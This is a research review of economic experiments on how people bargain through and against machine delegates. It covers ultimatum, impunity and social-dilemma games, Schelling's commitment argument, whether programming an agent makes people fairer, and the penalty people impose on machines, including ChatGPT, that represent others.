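# How people bargain through and against machine delegates: the experimental evidence

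## How can bargaining through a machine change what people do?

A machine delegate is software that makes or carries out bargaining decisions for a person, called the principal, who instructs it and bears the consequences. An auction site's automatic bidder is a simple example. The buyer enters a limit, and the program raises the bid in small steps until it wins or reaches that limit. A language model that haggles by email over a used car is a more elaborate one. Researchers study this kind of bargaining by giving people small sums to divide and varying whether a person or a program acts for each side.

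Some experiments test whether a principal instructs a delegate to do what she would do herself, or something kinder or harsher. Others test whether people treat a delegate as they would treat the human behind it. Both kinds use direct play as the comparison, where people make each decision themselves as it arises. The results can differ, since someone could write generous instructions for her own software and still bargain hard against a stranger's. Researchers call it a machine penalty when people cooperate less with a counterpart they take to be a machine, or give it worse terms. When the machine is a delegate, its principal bears the penalty because she receives what the delegate earns.

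### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a few simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, say 20 lottery tickets. The other player, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players cared only about tickets, the responder would accept one rather than get none, so the proposer would offer one.

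In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and responders usually reject offers of around 20 per cent, according to the summary in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), which reports a set of experiments with machine delegates. With 20 tickets, proposers would therefore usually offer eight to ten, and responders would often reject an offer of four.

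A proposer could offer nine tickets out of a sense of fairness or out of fear of rejection. The impunity game helps separate the two. It has the same rules as the ultimatum game, except that if the responder rejects the offer, only the responder loses their share. Proposers offer less than in the ultimatum game but still more than zero, and fear of losing their own share cannot explain what they still give.

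Behavioural economists count a player as fair if she offers even splits and refuses uneven ones. A fair proposer therefore gives more, while a fair responder refuses more, which looks a lot like toughness to the proposer. A principal who tells her delegate to turn down an offer of four tickets may be upholding a norm or holding out for a better deal. The impunity game also helps separate these motives, because holding out has no bargaining value in it.

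In a social dilemma, each person gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate. Suppose two players hold 10 tickets each and can keep them or pass them to the other, with the experimenter doubling whatever they pass. Each ends with 20 if both pass and 10 if both keep. But a player who keeps while the other passes ends with 30 and leaves the other with nothing, so keeping leaves a player with more tickets whatever the other does.

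Experimenters can also choose between showing the responder an actual offer and using the strategy method, which means asking her in advance whether she would accept each possible offer, from one ticket up to 20. Economists devised this method to see whole strategies rather than single reactions. A person does almost exactly the same thing when she programs a delegate to respond to offers, and this similarity matters for the predictions below.

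### The advantage of being unable to concede

The classic reason to expect a delegate to change a bargain comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, and each side would retreat within that range if it had to. The side that concedes does so because it expects the other not to. Schelling concluded that, paradoxically, a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat.

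Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he merely says so, the seller has every reason to doubt him. Schelling suggested that the buyer make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

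An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling imagined a buyer acting for a board of directors that has authorized $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows all this, arguing with the agent is pointless. This is strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent, with chosen instructions or incentives, in order to change how the other side behaves. In Schelling's second version, the agent has incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more credibly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

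Suppose a responder bargaining over the 20 tickets hands her decision to a delegate that always rejects offers below nine. A self-interested proposer who knows this rule offers nine and keeps 11, because a lower offer would leave him with nothing and a higher one would leave him with less than 11. If he does not know the rule, he might offer four in the hope of keeping 16. The delegate would apply the same rule and reject the offer, and both would get nothing.

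The proposer does not need to be certain that the delegate has the rule. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *p* that it does, and that otherwise it will accept four. Offering nine gives him 11 tickets for sure, while offering four gives him 16 with probability 1 − *p*. The safe offer is better on average when 11 exceeds 16(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 5/16, about 31 per cent. A moderately believable rule can therefore be enough to raise his offer. A hidden rule has no strategic benefit, and the responder loses the four tickets she might otherwise have taken.

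Schelling saw several ways for the tactic to fail. The seller might pay the third party to the bet a little to release the buyer. The software equivalent would be a principal who can edit the delegate's rule after seeing the offer, which gives the proposer less reason to take the rule seriously. The other side can also commit. If the proposer's delegate may never offer more than eight tickets and the responder's may never accept less than nine, there is no deal, even though there are 20 tickets to divide. And a seller who is angry enough may refuse out of spite.

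Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this argument without a delegate. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds, each with a new opponent. Pairs divided 12 euros; if they failed to agree, the proposer got two euros and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer could not see. In a second version, the responder's minimum was binding, and the proposer saw it before making his offer. If both players were purely self-interested, the responder would then set a minimum of ten euros, leaving the proposer the two he would get without a deal.

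No responder went that far, and most asked for about half. Still, by the last round, responders with a visible, binding minimum set it about 2.7 euros higher than those with a hidden one and earned about 2.3 euros more. Agreement was also 21 percentage points more likely. In a third version, both players could commit at once, which in Schelling's account leads to stalemate, but pairs learned to commit to equal halves and almost always reached a deal. Visible commitment therefore raises a responder's share, up to roughly an even split. When people could bind themselves, they chose minimums close to a rule that rejects anything under nine of 20 tickets, not one that rejects anything under 19, though the higher rule would also work against a purely self-interested proposer.

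### What human delegates led researchers to expect

Experiments with human delegates complicate Schelling's account. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) added a delegate to a simple ultimatum game, for the proposer in some treatments and for the responder in others. As Chlaß and Miettinen summarise the results, a delegate helped whichever party used one if the other side could observe the delegate's incentives. For responders, this is what Schelling would predict. His argument also fits what happened when the responder's delegation was unobserved. The responder's share fell below what it was without a delegate, because proposers took the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

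The proposer's gain is harder to explain. A proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a final offer, so he doesn't need an agent to commit him to it. Yet his share rose when he used a delegate, whether using one was required or optional. Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that something other than commitment explained the gain. One possible explanation is that an intermediary draws some of the anger at a low offer away from the proposer. De Melo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others in which consumers reacted less angrily to a steep price rise when a drug company acted through an intermediary than when it raised the price itself.

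Delegation may also change what the principal is willing to do. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Hamman and colleagues proposed that delegation lets people avoid direct responsibility for a selfish act. A principal can choose an agent who will share little instead of making that decision herself. The usual economic reason for hiring an agent, that the agent is better at the task, doesn't apply here because giving away money takes no special skill.

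Agents do not always make bargaining harsher. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire agents to make the proposal in a variant of the ultimatum game. Proposals were significantly higher when principals had to use agents than when they made the proposals themselves. Choy and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to whether the responder can reject and how the contract pays the agent. This seems plausible, since an agent who loses his fee when a deal collapses, for instance, has a reason to offer more than his principal would.

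### Rival predictions for machines

Two lines of reasoning lead to opposite forecasts of how people will instruct a machine delegate.

The pessimistic forecast is that bargaining through a program will make people less fair, because it distances them from the other person. In work that de Melo and colleagues review, people offered much less when neither their counterpart nor the experimenter could identify them, offered more to friends than to strangers, and cooperated more with people who were physically close. If distance weakens concern for fairness, we would expect principals to tell their delegates to offer less than they would offer when bargaining directly.

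The optimistic forecast rests on people deciding in advance. A responder who programs a delegate has to consider every offer it might meet, whereas in direct play she reacts to only one. Her answers should be consistent, since it would be odd to accept three tickets and refuse five, and a norm such as "about half" is an easy way to make them so. The strategy method provides some evidence for this. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and others which found that the method raised the shares proposers offered and made responders more likely to reject unfair ones. But *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 comparisons of the method with direct responses and found no difference in 16 of them, so the effect is not dependable. The argument is also stronger for responders than for proposers, since a proposer's instruction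 in a one-round game can be a single number.

*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), an earlier paper by the same team, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, gave different reasons for the optimistic forecast. It argued that a delegate is a lasting expression of its principal's values and may meet many counterparts, so the principal has reason to think about reputation and the long run. It added that psychological distance can lead people to think more abstractly, and that people who think about the bigger picture tend to cooperate more, so distance could make people fairer rather than harsher. The reputation argument is perhaps the weaker of the two when participants are anonymous and meet each counterpart once, as they did in that experiment.

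Earlier studies of people who wrote programs to play for them had mixed results. Barbara Grosz and colleagues found that people were more demanding through a program than in person, while other researchers found no difference.

The two forecasts conflict only when a person bargains through their own delegate. Someone who plays directly against a stranger's delegate still decides in the moment, so the forecast that deciding in advance makes people fairer doesn't apply, and distance is a reason to expect less fairness.

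### Fixed rules and discretion

All these predictions depend on how much the principal leaves to the machine. A delegate with a fixed rule carries out a decision its principal has already made, such as "offer eight" or "reject anything below nine". A delegate with discretion receives a goal, such as "get me a good price", and works out the offers itself. De Melo and colleagues began with fixed rules so that the humans specified every decision. Language-model delegates usually have a lot of discretion.

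This difference matters for Schelling's argument. A fixed rule can serve as a commitment if the other side can see it and knows it won't change. If a delegate can choose to concede, the other side has reason to press it, unless the delegate's own incentives keep it firm, as the insurer's do.

How specific the instruction is also matters for responsibility. A principal who types "offer two tickets" has made the selfish choice herself and can't easily blame the software. If she asks only for a good price and the machine then offers two, she is closer to the principals in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, who could leave the unpleasant part to somebody else. She also hasn't had to decide what to do about each possible offer, which is the exercise that was supposed to make her fairer.

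When a delegate has discretion, the person receiving an offer has a harder time telling what the principal intended. People accept an unfair offer much more readily from someone who had to decide at random than from someone who chose it. A low offer from a delegate that follows a fixed rule is plainly the principal's choice, but the same offer from a delegate with discretion might be what the principal wanted or what the machine selected as a good opening bid.

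## Do people instruct machines to act more fairly than they act themselves?

In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, people generally instructed machines to act more fairly than they acted themselves, if acting fairly includes refusing bad offers as well as making good ones. Their 2018 article reports four experiments with Americans who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received $2 and played for tickets in a $30 lottery. Participants believed they were dealing with other people or with other people's agents, but every counterpart's moves were scripted.

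### Proposers offered slightly more

In the first experiment, 197 proposers divided 20 tickets, once under ultimatum rules and once under impunity rules. Some made their offers directly, and others entered their offers into a "computer agent", which made them on their behalf. Across the two games, proposers who used the agent offered 7.22 tickets on average, and those who made their offers directly offered 6.39.

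That difference is less than one ticket, or about 4 per cent of the sum, and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.043). In the 2016 paper by de Melo and colleagues, participants answered a questionnaire before the games that sorted them into cooperators and non-cooperators. The cooperators offered 2.6 tickets more, while the gap between programmers and direct players was only about 0.8. The 2016 result probably shouldn't count as a second confirmation, because its design, sample (194 people) and averages (7.09 and 6.33) are so close to the other paper's that the two probably describe largely the same data.

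A higher offer in the ultimatum game can also be prudent. The script accepted any offer of ten or more, took eight or nine with a 75 per cent chance and four to seven with a 25 per cent chance, and rejected anything lower. Against that script, offering ten left the proposer with ten tickets for certain, while offering eight left nine on average and offering four left only four. Participants didn't know these odds, but thinking harder about rejection would have led them to raise their offers, just as thinking harder about fairness would. Prudence gives no reason to offer more in the impunity game, though, and the 2016 paper found no sign that the effect of programming differed between the two games. Generosity therefore seems to explain part of the effect, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference between two small effects.

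### Responders refused much more

In the second experiment, 198 people played the responder and received unfair offers of two or three tickets out of 20. Direct players saw the offer before deciding whether to accept it. Programmers decided beforehand, for every possible offer, whether their agent should accept it. Direct players accepted 62 per cent of the unfair offers, while the programmed agents accepted 39 per cent.

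This effect is far larger than the one on offers, and it goes against the prediction that distance makes people less fair. Programmers felt more distant from their counterparts than direct players did (an average of 3.20 against 2.70 on a seven-point scale), but they held to the norm more firmly.

This result is also a little surprising if refusals come from anger. De Melo and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Sanfey and others, who argued that people reject unfair offers from humans more often than from computers because the human offers upset them more. On that account, people who fill in a table in advance should refuse less, because they have not yet received an insulting offer. They refused more, which suggests that receiving an actual offer increases the temptation to take the two tickets more than it increases the annoyance.

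The fourth experiment used a more realistic negotiation. Each of 96 participants tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, negotiating the price, the warranty and the length of the financing contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, which converted into lottery tickets, and sellers who reached no agreement earned nothing. Whatever the seller did, the scripted buyer's first offer was worth only 30 points to the seller, and its sixth and last was worth only 140.

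Programmers taught their agent by example. For each of seven rounds, they saw three sample offers and either accepted each one or wrote a counteroffer. The experimenters told them machine learning would extend their answers to any other case. Of the programmed agents, 23 per cent reached a deal, compared with 44 per cent of the people who negotiated directly. Between the first round and the last, direct negotiators lowered their demands by an average of 266 points, while programmed agents lowered theirs by an average of 80.

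De Melo and colleagues count this as the same concern for fairness, but that interpretation is harder to defend here. Sellers didn't know what any deal was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't identify an even split. A seller who held out may have been enforcing a norm or may simply have wanted more points. The sample offers could also have raised programmers' expectations. In round six, programmers considered the buyer's 140-point offer alongside examples worth 315 and 405 points, which direct negotiators never saw. A programmer who took these examples as a guide to what buyers might offer had reason to hold out.

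The effect on the other side also differs across the experiments. A programmed proposer gives the other player more. A programmed responder in the ultimatum game gives up two or three tickets by rejecting an offer, and the proposer loses 17 or 18. In the phone sale, firmness gained the programmers nothing because the buyer was a fixed script that did not respond to it, though a real buyer might have given way. If both groups struck deals of similar value, the programmers earned about half as much as the direct negotiators.

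### Does the delegate have to be a machine?

The third experiment tested whether the software mattered. It repeated the responder design with 300 people and added a group that used the strategy method, filling in the same kind of table to record their own decisions, without an agent. This group accepted 46 per cent of the unfair offers, compared with 45 per cent for people who programmed an agent and 60 per cent for direct players.

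A companion paper, *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), tested a human delegate in place of the machine. Some of its 145 responders told another participant, who had no stake in the lottery, which offers to accept on their behalf. The acceptance rate was 38 per cent through the human delegate, 37 per cent through a computer agent and 53 per cent in direct play.

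Responders seem to be influenced mainly by having to decide before they see an offer, and very little by the machine itself. This also helps reconcile these results with those of Hamman and colleagues, whose principals could leave the selfish act to a human agent, whereas the principals in the 2017 experiment had to write down an answer for each offer. A product designer could get the effect by asking users to fill in a table of answers, and might lose it by building a machine that doesn't need one.

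### Thinking through every case, or feeling less tempted

De Melo and colleagues attribute their results to deliberation. Their explanation matches the optimistic forecast, in which planning for every case leads people to rely on a fairness norm. The responder experiments fit this explanation well, but the proposer experiment doesn't, because its programmers entered a single number, just as the direct players did. The team also didn't run a strategy-method group for proposers, so the evidence that deciding in advance accounts for the whole effect comes only from responders.

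The extra 0.83 of a ticket, if it is real, needs another explanation. In 2016 the team favoured a concern for reputation. The 2018 article largely drops that explanation because the encounters were anonymous and one-off, though people may still bring habits from ordinary life, where others hear about how they behave. The article relies instead on the link between distance and abstract thinking, citing Jens Agerström and Fredrik Björklund's finding that people were readier to commit to moral behaviour in the distant future than in the near future. But the gap between programming an agent and watching it play was presumably only minutes, so that finding may not apply.

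The team's next paper, *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), offered a related explanation and reported five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. In the first, as described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans each travelled in a simulated car and played a social dilemma with three others. For each of ten stops, they chose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment. The players chose simultaneously and without communicating. Half decided at each stop, and half programmed the car in advance. The programmers were more likely to leave the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless they had rated themselves.

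Leaving the air conditioning off is better evidence of concern for others than the refusals are, because the player gives up something for the group and can't be mistaken for a tough bargainer. Jonathan Gratch said in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that research on human intermediaries had led the team to expect more selfishness.

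Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. In the second, programming the car made participants pay less attention to the selfish short-term reward, which led them to cooperate more. In the third, participants could reprogram the car during play, and programming still increased cooperation. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to their counterparts' behaviour. According to Pacific Standard, programming increased cooperation whether the others were cooperative or competitive. The fifth replaced the cars with an abstract social dilemma and produced the same effect, so the effect does not depend on people's attitudes to driving or the environment.

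Salience fits more of the evidence than deliberation does, because it could account for both more generous offers and more frequent refusals, each of which means giving up an immediate reward. A proposer who enters one number in advance may feel less drawn to the tickets she could keep, and a responder filling in a table may feel less drawn to the two tickets she could take. But the team tested salience in the vehicle dilemma, not in the ultimatum game, and salience and deliberation could both play a role.

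The reprogramming result also shows that the effect does not depend on commitment. Schelling's bargainer gains because he cannot retreat, but these participants could change their instructions at any stop and still cooperated more.

A later experiment, apparently with Chinese participants, also found that people cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance than when they interacted directly. In one version, the car came with initial decisions that participants could change, and people cooperated more when those decisions were more cooperative. Whoever writes a delegate's default settings may therefore influence how much its principals cooperate. Participants mixed cooperation and defection more than those in Western experiments, many of whom always cooperated or always defected. The researchers attributed this difference to culture, but a comparison with other people's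 published results can't rule out differences in recruitment or procedure.

### Groups that share a risk

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money and contribute zero, two or four units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses it. A player who contributes an even share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds, whereas a player who contributes nothing to a group that fails keeps four on average. The main temptation is to let the others pay, because a player who contributes nothing keeps all 40 if the group still reaches 120.

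When people played for themselves, eight of 12 groups reached the target. In a second condition, each participant picked one of five ready-made agents, which the experimenters identified only by letters. One agent never contributed, two always gave the same positive amount, and two reacted to what the others had given. Thirteen of 15 groups in this condition reached the target. In a third condition, participants set an agent's first contribution and its later reactions themselves, and seven of eight groups succeeded. About 8 per cent of these custom agents never contributed, while around 40 per cent were set to give more when the others gave too little.

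Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret the agents as commitment devices. A person who sees others holding back may hold back too, out of resentment or fear of betrayal, while an agent follows its program. But the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, since two more successes among the 12 human groups would have closed most of the gap. Payoffs also varied more when people used agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

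The same team ran a larger test with 460 people in groups of four, and groups with agents no longer succeeded more often than groups without them (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*). The target was 80, and groups that missed it had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. When players could give zero, two or four units per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them but succeeded no more often. When players could give any whole number from zero to four, groups with agents contributed about as much as groups without them but succeeded less often than those groups, which reached the target 91 per cent of the time.

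Terrucha and colleagues attribute many of the failures to imprecise programs. Some groups overshot the target, others fell just short, and nobody could adjust an agent during the game. A group playing for themselves who see in round nine that they are six units short can make up the difference. An agent's inability to react keeps resentment from affecting its play, but also prevents this kind of correction.

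Agents did seem to help people recover from a bad start. After the first game, participants unexpectedly learned that they would play again with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them. In the version with three options, groups without agents that had failed because of free riders tended to give up in the second game. Groups with agents kept contributing, even though they had experienced more failure and inequality. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, treats this persistence as further support for the commitment account, but also notes that several experiments found more selfishness and cheating under delegation.

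### Programs that drive a harder bargain

Some of the contrary evidence is older than the work of de Melo's team. Computer scientists had asked ordinary people to program agents because they wanted cheap stand-ins for human subjects. For example, a company could test a pricing scheme for an online market on such agents before trying it on customers. This only works if people program agents to do what they would do themselves. Several studies found that they did, in tasks including economic exchanges and simulated parking.

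Barbara Grosz and colleagues found that programmed agents demanded more than people did in Colored Trails, a game that resembles a negotiation with alternating offers. De Melo and colleagues use this finding in two ways in their 2018 article. In the introduction, they list it among the evidence that people program agents to be less fair. Later, when setting up the phone sale, they cite it as a reason to expect programmed agents to be tougher on an unfair buyer, and they count that toughness as a greater concern for fairness. Both readings are possible, because whether a demanding agent looks greedy or principled depends on whether its counterpart is reasonable or greedy. The phone sale can't distinguish between them because its buyer was always unfair. A version with a buyer who opened near the middle would help, because if programmers still held out for more, fairness would be a poor description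 of their behavior.

Two other results also complicate the claim that people instruct machines to act more fairly than they act themselves. Avshalom Elmalech, David Sarne and Noa Agmon found that people who programmed an agent made choices that favoured themselves more and were closer to those game theory recommends. Amos Azaria, Ariella Richardson and Avi Rosenfeld used a game in which players can trust each other and take revenge for betrayal. They found that programming an agent left trust unchanged and slightly increased revenge. De Melo and colleagues object that agents played only agents and humans played only humans in this experiment, so the change in opponent could have caused the difference.

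One way to reconcile these findings is that deciding in advance makes people apply whatever standard the task offers. With 20 tickets to divide, the obvious standard is half. In a trading problem with a calculable best answer, someone who thinks ahead is more likely to find it, and may look more selfish as a result. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied the standard while holding the rest of the task constant. If it is right, the ultimatum results are a weak guide to how a person would instruct software to sell her car. She doesn't know the buyer's limit and has no obvious halfway point to aim for, so she is closer to the phone sellers, whose agents mostly failed to reach a deal.

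## How do people treat a machine that represents someone else?

People tend to offer a machine less than they would offer a person, even when the machine represents a person, but they seem no more likely to reject its offers. Both findings come from the experiments in which de Melo and colleagues asked people to program agents. The team also told some participants that they faced another person and others that they faced a computer agent deciding on another person's behalf. Proposers offered humans an average of 7.27 of the 20 tickets and humans' agents 6.34. Responders accepted 50 per cent of unfair offers from humans and 52 per cent from agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

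### What happens when both sides delegate

Programming an agent raised a proposer's offer by 0.83 of a ticket, and facing one lowered it by 0.93. If the two effects simply add, the averages imply these offers:

| | To a human | To a human's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer decides directly | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Proposer programs an agent | 7.7 | 6.8 |

When both sides delegate, the responder gets an offer only a tenth of a ticket lower than when neither does. When only one person delegates, that person offers more as a proposer and receives lower offers as a responder.

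The estimate that the effects nearly cancel is rough. Given the margins of error, the combined effect could be about a ticket in either direction. Even if offers were equal, outcomes could differ. Programmed responders refused far more unfair offers than direct players did, so two delegates might fail to agree more often than their principals would.

De Melo and colleagues suggest that psychological distance explains why machines get worse offers than people but are refused no more often, but their evidence is thin. They first used their distance questionnaire in the second experiment, where responders felt about as distant from human proposers (2.89 on the seven-point scale) as from machine ones (2.97). That could explain why responders treated the two alike, but the team didn't measure how distant proposers felt when they made worse offers to machines.

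Guilt and envy fit the pattern better. In earlier work by de Melo and others, people felt less guilt towards computers than towards humans and offered computers less, but felt just as much envy when a computer made them an unfair offer. Guilt discourages proposers from taking more, and envy pushes responders to refuse, so people should offer machines less but refuse their offers just as often.

### Taking advantage of a machine, or mistrusting it

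People might also cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to cooperate less. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people to test this explanation against another, that people take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate.

The clearest result came from a trust game. The first player can stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player to decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and nothing for her partner. Karpus and colleagues told participants that their AI partner was being developed to reason much like humans, and they set it to cooperate as often as human players had.

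Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75 per cent returned the trust when the partner was a human, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI. Mistrust can't explain this gap, because these players already knew that their partner had cooperated. They also hadn't expected the AI to be less trusting, since 79 per cent had predicted that a human would trust them and 83 per cent that an AI would.

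In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 49 per cent with humans to 36 per cent with AI. It did not reliably fall in the stag hunt, where a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. She could still beat her partner by defecting, but she would earn fewer points herself. Few people did this to the AI, which suggests that they wanted to earn money rather than beat a machine.

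"Exploitation" may be a strong word for some of this behavior. A second player who takes the extra 30 points deprives a human partner of 70, whereas the AI's points in the original trust game didn't go to any person. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in a replication by telling some participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game, though the effect weakened in another game. But an institution is a poor substitute for an individual principal, and the team said later studies should test machines whose earnings matter to a particular person.

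The size of the penalty also seems to depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and the earlier American participants played the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma. Japanese second players returned an AI's trust 56 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AI at almost the same rate (41 and 42 per cent). Those who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did so, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from zero to six.

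The data don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese second players returned a human's trust 66 per cent of the time, ten percentage points more often than an AI's, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed across the two games. There is stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan, though it comes mainly from the trust game. The guilt result fits the explanation above, but it can't show that guilt restrained the participants, because they reported their feelings after making their choices.

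### Does it help if a person receives the money?

Many experiments on the machine penalty don't separate the effect of dealing with a machine from the effect of dealing with a partner whose earnings benefit nobody. In *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014), 47 people divided 20 lottery tickets in a dictator game, in which the recipient must accept whatever the giver offers. They gave about 33 per cent of the tickets to humans and 15 per cent to computers. The paper attributes the gap to group loyalty, with humans as "us" and computers as "them". But the experimenters had also told participants that nobody would get the prize if a computer won the lottery, so a giver who cared only about other people had no reason to give a computer anything.

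In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested whether people treat a machine differently when a person receives its earnings. In their online experiment, 1,198 participants repeatedly chose between two splits of money, one of which was better for themselves. They chose the less selfish split about 30 per cent of the time with a human partner and about 24 per cent of the time with a machine whose earnings went to a person, whether that person was the programmer or an uninvolved participant. The rate fell to 13 per cent when the machine kept the money and to 9 per cent when nobody received it. Having a human beneficiary therefore closed roughly two thirds of the gap between how participants treated machines and how they treated people.

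Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to their partner's earnings. Participants who were ahead would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by a pound, about 31 pence if the partner was a machine earning for a person, and almost nothing if the machine had no human beneficiary. Participants who were behind gave up little or nothing, with no clear difference between types of partner. This resembles the pattern of guilt and envy in the ultimatum experiments, where people care less about having more than their partner when the partner is a machine, but dislike having less just as much.

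Telling people nothing about who received the machine's earnings had almost the same effect as telling them that the machine kept the money. Of the participants who had played without this information, 42 per cent said they believed that nobody received the earnings, compared with 18 per cent of people who had only read the instructions. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed what made selfishness easier to justify. This matters for much of the literature because 132 of the 160 experiments they reviewed gave participants no information about the machine's earnings.

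### Being labelled as AI in a three-way bargain

In a more competitive setting, telling people that a machine acted for someone had little visible effect. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, and the points lost value over time. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, and players could not see their own label. The people labelled AI therefore had no reason to bargain differently, which makes this an unusually clean test of how others treated them.

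In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. They took part in fewer of the final deals, 83.5 per cent compared with 88.2 per cent, and received less when they did take part. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29 per cent of the earnings gap to exclusion and 71 per cent to worse terms. In an earlier experiment with the same game, by contrast, women earned less than men mostly because others left them out of deals.

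Players labelled AI got worse terms from the opening offer onward. Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label first offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Players who were labelled AI without knowing it did much the same. The gap persisted even in deals that all three players accepted, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

Godazgar and colleagues also predicted that players would exploit AI partners, keeping more points in a two-player deal when their partner was labelled AI. Players kept 5.37 points with an AI and 5.26 with a human, but the difference was not significant on the paper's main test (p = 0.089). On the one-sided test the team had planned in advance, the difference in points would be significant, but the difference in money would not. A small effect is therefore still possible.

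Half the groups were told that other players might be AI agents, and half that other players might have delegated their decisions to one. The gap between the labels was £0.160 a round under the first description and £0.148 under the second. To check whether the description made no meaningful difference, the team used an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out every effect above a chosen size. The team had set that size at about £0.071, and the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051).

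The best estimate is that calling the machine a delegate had almost no effect, but the data can't rule out that it removed a large part of the penalty, because £0.071 is almost half of the whole gap.

A difference in design could explain why having a human beneficiary helped so much more in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues than in the one by Godazgar and colleagues. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants who would receive the money, while Godazgar and colleagues said only that other players "might have delegated their decisions". Participants who have to work out for themselves who benefits may well forget about the beneficiary if they have a reason to.

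The games also involve different motives. Someone dividing money with a passive recipient only has to decide how generous to be, but a player in a three-way bargain also has to guess what each opponent will accept. If she thinks an AI will settle for less, she may offer it less no matter how much she cares about the person it represents. Repeating the three-player game while clearly telling players that another participant will receive the AI's bonus would help separate these explanations.

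### When ChatGPT decides for someone

The machine in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues did little more than collect money for its beneficiary, and people played the AI roles in the three-way bargain. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), an early version of ChatGPT made decisions for participants, and both people in each pair received the resulting payoffs. The main experiment had 2,905 participants. In four of its six treatments, participants stated what they would do if their partner decided personally and what they would do if ChatGPT decided instead.

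Proposers in an ultimatum game offered 4.81 of ten units when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. That gap is a slightly smaller share of the sum than the one de Melo and colleagues found. Responders barely changed the minimum they would accept (4.12 units from a human and 4.17 from ChatGPT), so here too the person represented by the machine lost mainly through lower offers.

But these participants also trusted the machine less than a human, unlike those in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. Only 62 per cent were willing to trust ChatGPT with money, compared with 74 per cent for a human. When playing with ChatGPT, they were also less likely to pick the most popular answer in a game that rewarded both players for naming the same planet. Nobody can exploit a partner in that game, so the drop must come from uncertainty about what the machine would do. Some of this mistrust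 was misplaced, since ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

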